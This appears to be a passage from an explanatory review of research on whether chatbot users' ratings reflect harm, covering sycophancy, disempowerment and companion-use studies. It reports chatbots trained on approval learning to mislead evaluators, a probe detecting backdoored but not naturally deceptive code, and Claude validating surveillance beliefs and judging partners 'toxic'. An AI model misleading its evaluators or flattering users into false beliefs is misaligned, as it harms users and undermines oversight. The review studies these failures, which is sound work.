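Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements, and the students judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's than on the original's. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not come from a few careless people. When they rewarded the chatbots for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the chatbots' mistakes misled people far less often.

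The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too much to read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the chatbot's argument. Many chatbot users check even less, but someone with an hour and a good reason to be suspicious would do better. The programming reward was also unusually easy to exploit. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how the students checked code.

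Wen and colleagues also adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, but it did little better than chance on the chatbot that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

These chatbots had no information about the individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that worked on people in general. Williams and colleagues argue that the results therefore likely understate what training on users' own ratings would do, since users reveal a great deal about themselves. That is plausible, but the evidence for targeting comes from the simulations, because Wen and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot would single out the people who are easiest to mislead.

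Later research has extended both studies. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) covers measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) looks beyond deception to persuasion that distorts or coerces. It also cites 2026 work by Hu and colleagues in which interactions with biased users made models more dishonest. Two other groups it cites tried to reduce deception, either by penalising it directly during training or by having models monitor themselves.

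## Do real users give harmful conversations good ratings?

The simulated users in the previous section rewarded harmful encouragement because researchers had instructed them to. Sharma and colleagues found that real users of Claude, who had no such instructions, were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. However, this result is partly due to how the study identified such conversations.

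### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered if their beliefs about their situation are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each form of disempowerment.

Reality distortion potential means the chatbot could leave a user with a false belief. Claude usually did this by agreeing with what the user already suspected. Some users described technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain".

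A conversation has value judgement distortion potential when the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong. Some users asked Claude whether their partner was manipulative and accepted its judgement that the partner was "toxic".

Action distortion potential arises when users hand over personal decisions to a chatbot. For example, some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and followed its instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

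None of this proves harm, since a message drafted by Claude may say exactly what the user means. Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which makes harm possible whether or not the doctor misuses it.

To find out how common these patterns were, the researchers took a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of the researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential in the remaining 110,000 as none, mild, moderate or severe.

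According to Anthropic, severe potential appeared in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations on personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

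These rates are approximate. When Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against a person's grades for 50 conversations, it gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is an easy standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms, which matters a lot when the problem is rare. If Opus wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion it found. In a separate test, Haiku missed some cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have graded moderate or severe.

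### How users rated these conversations

The researchers studied ratings in a different sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs up. The researchers compared this baseline with the approval rate for conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also looked for conversations in which distortion seemed to have actually happened, for example because the user had adopted a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice.

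| Kind of distortion | Approval when there was moderate or severe potential | Approval when it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other fictions. Some had lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most still believed the fictions and so had no reason to complain. By contrast, people who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted knew something had gone wrong. Ratings therefore reflected only the harm that users had noticed.

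That conclusion is sensible, but the split in the ratings is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A typical sign of an adopted false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", and a typical sign of a distorted action was "I regretted it instantly". A user who has just written the first remark is more likely to leave a thumbs up than one who has just written the second. A user who sent a damaging message and never connected it with the damage would probably not have been counted as a case. The result for value judgements is the least reliable, because the researchers found no confirmed examples to test that classifier on, and it detected no cases in the December sample.

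The main result has a similar weakness. Under the instructions for grading reality distortion, Opus had to treat repeated objections from the user as a sign that nothing was wrong. The instructions also described severe cases as ones where the user rarely objects. People who argue with Claude are probably more likely to give it a thumbs down. Leaving their conversations out of the flagged group would raise that group's approval rate, even if no users liked Claude's validation. On the other hand, random grading errors would mix ordinary conversations into the flagged group, making any real difference from the baseline look smaller.

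Timing could also have contributed a little. Flagged conversations were more common later in the period, when approval was generally higher. If their share had tripled steadily over the 13 full months, timing alone would have put their approval about one percentage point above the baseline. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern in every subject area.

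The comparison also doesn't show that users preferred the risky responses to better ones. They never saw a franker answer, which they might have liked just as much. The researchers also matched each rating with the whole conversation leading up to it, so a user may have approved of a helpful final reply in a conversation that Opus flagged for something Claude wrote much earlier.

These objections count more against the claim that people like being disempowered than against the claim that ratings are a poor warning signal. Ratings didn't fall when the risk was present, as a useful warning signal would have.

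### Who decides to rate

Haiku's filter kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations, but only 7% of the December conversations. The samples come from different periods, but the size of the gap suggests that people are much more likely to rate personal conversations than routine ones.

Approval rates are harder to compare if validating a dubious belief changes which users leave ratings. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied whether or not Claude validates the belief, and that satisfied and dissatisfied users are normally equally likely to rate. If validation makes satisfied users 1.5 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, approval rises from 80% to 86% with no change in satisfaction.

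The correction that Morandi and Viswanathan propose needs outside information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate, because the counts for a given topic depend on three unknown quantities:

thumbs up per conversation = q × a
thumbs down per conversation = (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of conversations that satisfy the user, and a and b are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will leave a rating. The counts of thumbs up and thumbs down aren't enough to determine all three. For example, 16 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down per 1,000 conversations could mean that 80% of conversations satisfy the user and everyone is equally likely to rate. They could also mean that only 50% do, but satisfied users are four times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

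For training, it matters less whether validating conversations get more approval because users are happier with them or because happy users are more likely to rate. A reward model built from raw thumbs ratings would learn to favor these conversations in either case.

### Why did flagged conversations become more common?

As flagged conversations increased, most sharply around June 2025, approval also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. A company that looked only at approval would have concluded that Claude was getting better.

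It may well have been getting better, since both trends have several possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the subjects people discussed changed. The six riskiest subjects, which included mental health and personal relationships, all grew as a share of rated conversations. But the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so this shift cannot be the whole explanation. It could still account for part of both trends, because people tend to be happier with personal conversations than with technical ones. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* reports OpenAI figures in which good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than 7 to 1 when people were expressing themselves, but by only 2.7 to 1 when they wanted technical help.

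Another possibility is that different people were leaving ratings. As Claude improved, fewer users may have had reason to complain about basic failures such as broken code, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of ratings. If 75.7% of 1,000 ratings were positive, removing 96 negative ones would raise approval to 83.7%. If none of those 96 conversations were flagged, the flagged share would rise by about a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. The loss of complaints could therefore explain the entire rise in approval but only a small rise in flagged conversations. The flagged share could have risen more if satisfied programmers had also stopped rating, as people might once good code becomes routine. Software development did shrink as a share of rated conversations.

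Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life disruption, increased especially fast, and by November 2025 about 4% of rated conversations showed a moderate level. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became so much harder within a year. They think it more likely that users grew more comfortable disclosing their problems, or that more vulnerable people began leaving ratings. Either change would give Claude more opportunities to respond badly, even if the model itself stayed the same.

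Finally, changes in the models may have caused the increase. The sharpest rise came shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase was spread over several months, whereas a worse model would probably have caused a jump on release. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Neither point rules out the new models as a cause, since users might need months to start trusting a more capable chatbot with personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues don't report running the same prompts through the old and new versions.

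Over 14 months, mental health and psychology became more popular subjects as conversations about them became riskier. The correlation between monthly popularity and the rate of disempowerment potential was 0.92. This doesn't show that the riskier conversations attracted users, because any two quantities that rise together for 14 months will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. For software development the correlation was −0.92, probably for much the same reason, since its popularity was falling.

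### Does a standard reward model favour these responses?

A reward model might learn to favour disempowering conversations if users approve of them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending at a point where Claude could respond badly, such as when a user asks it to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 that had most often drawn disempowering responses from a model told to be validating and decisive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each without those instructions, and Opus judged which ones supported the distortion. Finally, they applied best-of-N selection to groups of up to 32 responses.

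With the real reward model, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially as the groups grew larger. The share could have moved in either direction, as the researchers showed by also testing an artificial reward that always chose a disempowering response and another that always avoided one.

This result is meaningful because choosing the best of 32 responses is fairly strong optimisation. It can produce a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with 0.12 in the earlier worked example, where agreement rose from 30% to 54%. The covariance formula implies that the average link between disempowerment and reward was weak on these prompts. But an average can stay flat when a behaviour increases on some prompts and decreases on others, as Shapira and colleagues found with sycophancy. Reinforcement learning can also find responses too rare to appear among 32 samples.

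The test gives only limited reassurance about user ratings, because this reward model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as approval. A reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might behave differently. The standard model also did not correct the problem, so a company that wants fewer disempowering responses would need to explicitly reward avoiding them.

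It is also debatable whether some of the responses were harmful. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me" whether to keep working on a report. Both responses recommend eating first, then returning to work. The first gives firm orders, while the second adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. Opus classed only the first as disempowering. The reward model scored that response almost one point higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would choose it about 73% of the time. Many hungry people would also choose it, with good reason. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes classified similar-looking responses differently.

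### Failures that draw no complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures, a broader category than harm, in 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to the public release of their conversations in exchange for free access. Opus classified about 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user's reaction made the failure clearly visible, and the other 9% were mixed.

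The failures included confident wrong answers that users accepted and plausible responses that missed what the user wanted. Like reality distortion, these give the user no obvious reason to object. But most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, and Potts and Sudhof looked at what users wrote, not at thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

The 79% figure also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly, but people also leave without comment when an answer is good enough. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on 94% of a test sample, but both models could be wrong.

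To check whether the problem persisted, the researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to below 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user was there to react to the new responses.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often have the expertise to recognise a mistake. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about subjects where users rarely complain.

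## Does satisfaction now predict how users fare later?

Sharma and colleagues could see how people rated conversations that might distort their beliefs or decisions, but rarely what happened to those people afterwards. To find out, researchers have to question the same people again days, weeks or months later, as several teams did in 2025 and 2026. Most of these teams randomly assigned people to different chatbots or topics, and many also asked them to rate each conversation, so their results show whether the chatbots or topics people liked more also left them better off.

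### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers ran five studies with 3,075 people in the United States and published their plans for each before collecting the data. In the longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot.

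All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. The neutral one offered several perspectives, and a second pass through the model removed any validation. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which uncritical support could be harmful.

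The sycophantic chatbot got the best ratings. Its users found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. This last feeling kept growing over the three weeks, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

But these users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). If you picked one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

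The study's four main outcomes did not include social satisfaction. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of them (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself). On the fourth, the sycophantic group was more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to the chatbot. They still preferred friends and family, but by a margin 0.37 points smaller. General mood did not differ between the groups.

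The people without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so they weren't asked the weekly question about social satisfaction. The study therefore shows that the sycophantic chatbot did worse than the neutral one on this measure, but not that it left people less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

Ibrahim's team think that feeling easily understood by a chatbot makes people hold their friends to a higher standard. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. That figure is suggestive at best, because researchers can't randomly assign how understood a person feels. A separate experiment with 592 people gives the idea some support. After one conversation with the sycophantic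 chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

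An earlier experiment found a larger conflict between ratings and consequences, though it measured both in one sitting. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who got a sycophantic chatbot were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and a chatbot's reply to it. Those who read a sycophantic reply were 28% less willing to make amends.

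Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologised. In the companion experiment, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the many Reddit users who had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the difference in results combines the effects of flattery and criticism. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral replies in an additional study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Some of the harm attributed to flattery may therefore come from not hearing a useful objection.

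### Warmth that wears off

A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with everything the user says. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested friendliness on 2,028 UK adults over four weeks. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the internal activity of an open model from Meta to control how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal and emotional subjects or about British politics.

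After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that tested these chatbots only in single conversations would have greatly overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones a month later.

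Attachment, by contrast, increased. In weekly surveys, people reported feeling sadder when conversations ended as the month went on, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version also finished the study more interested in AI companionship, by about 6 points out of 100. The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, and very warm ones put people off.

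Kirk and colleagues found no sign that any of this improved or damaged people's health. They combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and social contact). The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. The margin of error on the emotional score was ±0.05, so this is good evidence that a month of short chats with a warm chatbot is neither better nor worse for the average adult than a month with a cold one.

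The subject of conversation did make a small difference. People assigned to emotional subjects rated their first conversation 3.9 points higher than people assigned to politics, but finished the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. A second sample of 1,506 people had only one conversation all month. People who talked about their feelings every weekday ended up about as well as this second sample, while those who talked about politics did somewhat better. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken the place of something more useful without doing damage themselves. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two samples, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

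One of the ratings did give some sign of this result. Over the month, people found the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones, although they liked them slightly more. So it can matter a good deal whether people are asked if a conversation helped or if they liked the chatbot.

### Advice, mood and an app that helped

The evidence on personal advice is mostly reassuring. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

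By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. Luettgau and colleagues also found that roughly 6% to 8% of people crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or had clearly worse symptoms, but the rate was much the same whatever they had talked about.

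The study filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, although fewer than 1% of participants would otherwise have received one. A single conversation is also weak evidence of how chatbots affect someone who confides in one every night. Still, for a typical adult with an ordinary problem, the study is decent evidence that one session of advice does no lasting harm and no more lasting good than a chat about gardening.

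Other studies have found benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people reported being happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal about the same topics. The study measured happiness only in the moment. Luettgau's participants also felt better right after talking about their hobbies, but the improvement had disappeared two to three weeks later.

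*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer-lasting benefit from a semester-long randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among people given the app, and their positive emotions also improved relative to the control group's. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who barely opened it, so the result can't be due to counting only enthusiastic users. The trial shows that a chatbot built to improve well-being can do so, but not that a general assistant trained partly on thumbs-up ratings will.

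Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall in loneliness, much of which would have happened anyway as the semester went on.

A five-day trial at Google DeepMind had no such group, so its most worrying result is hard to interpret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about the user, one had a memory of earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand. Over the five days, people came to find the chatbot more useful and feel closer to it, at about the same rate with all three versions.

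After five days, people who had used the first two versions felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice, but people who had used the questionnaire version did not. The difference between the questionnaire version and the one that knew nothing was significant for experts (d = 0.29) but just short of significant for friends. This is a guess, but Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a friend. Most of their many comparisons between the versions showed no difference. If the result is real, usefulness ratings did not reflect it, since they rose equally for all three versions.

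### Assigned use and chosen use

Engagement metrics are harder to interpret than ratings of an assigned chatbot, because people decide for themselves how much to use one. Suppose lonely people spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot and everyone else spends five. Heavy users will then be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Random assignment solves this problem only for what researchers assign, such as the chatbot's tone or the topic, and not for what participants then choose, including how long they talk.

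In Luettgau's trial, people who followed the chatbot's advice had better well-being at the second survey than people who ignored it. The same was true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with anyone's problems, so the difference may not mean the advice was effective. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both take advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

The same distinction applies to the best-known research on this subject, a pair of studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They tracked loneliness, time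 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between these groups. For example, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they had used the chatbot. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

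The earlier differences were already open to doubt, because adjusting for usage time undermines the randomisation. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4 minutes. Comparing people with equal usage therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, who may differ in other ways.

The time people chose to spend with ChatGPT was a better predictor. Those who used it more ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that the changes in socialising, dependence and problematic use were clearest among the tenth of participants who used it most. This result is a correlation, though people often cite it as evidence that heavy use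 harms users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, describes such links as "not causal".

Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for someone who goes through a break-up in the second week, feels lonelier and turns to ChatGPT as a result. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note more generally that when a user becomes isolated, chatbot use may have contributed to the isolation, resulted from it, or both.

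People randomly assigned the engaging voice instead of text used the chatbot about 42% more, yet OpenAI reports that the voice did not lead to worse outcomes. If time with the chatbot were itself harmful, one might expect some sign of it here. But the increase was less than two minutes a day, and the voice may have had benefits that offset any harm from the extra time. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the results can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

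The trial also lost many participants. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it, according to Phang and colleagues. Anyone who found the chatbot dull or the experience upsetting had a reason to leave. By comparison, 89% of the people in Kirk's four-week trial completed it. Because everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial had a chatbot, the small average falls in loneliness and socialising over the four weeks might have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Fang's team mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

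The second study, by Phang's team, examined ordinary use of ChatGPT by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying 4,076 users. Signs of emotional engagement were rare overall and concentrated in a small group, even among the heaviest users of the voice mode. The researchers followed about 6,000 of those heavy users for up to three months. Most changed little, and among the rest, emotional engagement grew for some and declined for others. OpenAI had no record of events in these users' lives, so it could not tell whether the chatbot caused either change.

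### A year on Character.AI

The longest follow-up also concerns use that people chose themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

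The paper's detailed results are more equivocal than the claim in its summary that sustained engagement was consistently associated with lower well-being. Intensity of chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later (a standardised coefficient of −0.03). There was an indirect link, because people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended still to do so a year later, and heavy users at that point tended to have lower well-being. This link was also about −0.03, so one standard deviation more use at the start went with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route.

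For the second half of the chain, Zhang and colleagues compare use and well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might feel worse and use the chatbot more as a result. The researchers favour the opposite explanation, that time with chatbots displaces time with people, and heavier users did report spending less time with others in person. But the researchers asked about that only in the second survey, so they can't show which came first, and both explanations could be true.

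Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because about 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could not be contacted. This makes the loss less damaging, since few people who could have answered failed to do so. But those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and reported lower well-being at the start than those who did not. The heaviest users, who matter most to the question, were the most likely to be missing. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, which helps with differences they had measured but can't be relied on for others.

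About a quarter of those who returned (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI. An engagement metric based on active users would have excluded them, whether they left because they felt better or worse.

### Which way did the ratings point?

The table shows what a company could have seen at the time alongside what researchers found later. It includes Cheng's experiment for comparison, although that experiment had no follow-up.

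| Study | People and length | Comparison | Signal at the time | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Sycophantic rated higher | Social satisfaction lower (d = 0.20), mood no different |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Warm liked more, equally helpful | Emotional and social health no different |
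| Kirk and colleagues | Same trial | Emotional or political topics | Emotional liked more, less helpful | Emotional health lower (0.06 standard deviations) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, two to three weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Well-being slightly lower after advice | Well-being no different |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | Questionnaire or no information | Equally useful | More comfort asking experts for advice with questionnaire |
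| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Engaging voice or text | Engaging voice used 42% more | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439, about a year | Heavy or light users (not randomised) | – | No direct link with well-being |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800, one session | Sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot | Sycophantic rated higher | Less willing to repair a conflict (same session) |

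The chatbot or topic that people preferred at the time did not leave them measurably better off later in any of the randomised comparisons. In most comparisons, the later outcomes were the same, so the preference did not predict them. In two cases, the outcome was slightly worse for the option people had liked more. The larger of those effects, on social satisfaction, was 0.19 points on a seven-point scale.

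These results don't show that high ratings are generally a bad sign, because the researchers chose to vary flattery, warmth and emotional talk, which they suspected people might enjoy without benefiting. If they had compared a chatbot that gives correct medical information with one that makes it up, the accurate one might well have had both higher ratings and better outcomes. The results apply much more to changes in a chatbot's manner, which was the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update, than to changes in its competence.

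The small effects are also averages across fairly ordinary adults, most of them paid to hold short conversations. In Ibrahim's long study, the effects on the main outcomes were no stronger for people who had weaker social ties, were more agreeable or trusted AI more at the start. That is some evidence against the idea that only vulnerable people are affected, but the trials included few people in crisis and no children. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from people using a chatbot for their own reasons.

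Comparing groups doesn't show whether the individuals who give high ratings are the ones who fare well. Kirk's team came closest to checking this by tracking how much each participant liked the chatbot over the month and how sad they were when conversations ended. For 63% of people, the two measures rose or fell together. For 23%, liking fell while sadness at parting grew, which the researchers regard as a possible early sign of dependence. About one extra person in every 23 showed this pattern with warm chatbots, and about one extra in every 11 when a warm chatbot was combined with emotional topics. The pattern is a trend in survey answers, not a diagnosis, and the study was too short to show what became of those people.

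## In what sense is a satisfied user harmed?

In research by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred the kind of sycophantic chatbot that left users slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Readers may fairly ask why a social satisfaction score should outweigh what people choose for themselves. If adults like a chatbot and keep coming back, perhaps outsiders have no standing to call the result harmful.

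### The case against second-guessing users

People usually know their own lives best. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night knows better than a researcher with a seven-point scale how lonely their evenings are and what else they have tried. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that even when an outsider is right, a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything.

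Experts also have a poor record when they override people's own judgment of what is good for them. American doctors commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients well into the 1960s to spare them distress. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In both cases, the experts were confident and the people they meant to help had little say.

GPT-4o's users have made the same complaint about OpenAI. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days after users protested. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Another compared OpenAI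 to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. A Reddit user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

OpenAI and these users disagreed about what counted as an improvement. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's advances. The #keep4o community, which campaigns for GPT-4o's return, considers talk of "unhealthy attachment" stigmatising. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch people to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model they had picked.

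OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that its newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at roughly 100,000 people. A campaign to save the model was still going eight months later, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. One supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the trained model so that the company would no longer have to run it.

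China went further on 15 July 2026, when the government brought in rules against chatbots that pander to users or foster emotional dependence at the expense of real relationships. At least two large platforms removed companions that users had created. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes a restaurant owner, Cheng Yu, who often worked until nearly one in the morning and then told her companion about her day. After it vanished, she read their old conversations at night until she fell asleep. The removal hurt her immediately, and nobody knows whether it will do her any good.

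Sam Altman defended adults' freedom in similar terms when critics objected to OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content, replying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). His position could still be right even though OpenAI profits from it.

The objection applies most strongly to taking things away from people and much less to measuring harm, because describing a harm doesn't force anyone to do anything. A doctor can tell a smoker about lung damage and leave the decision to the smoker. A company also cannot avoid making choices for its users. It decides how strongly to reward agreeable answers in training, and users never see the chatbot that a different decision would have produced.

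Respecting people's choices also requires considering what they thought they were choosing. Someone who thanks a booking assistant because they wrongly believe it booked their flight has not chosen to miss the trip.

### Four standards of harm

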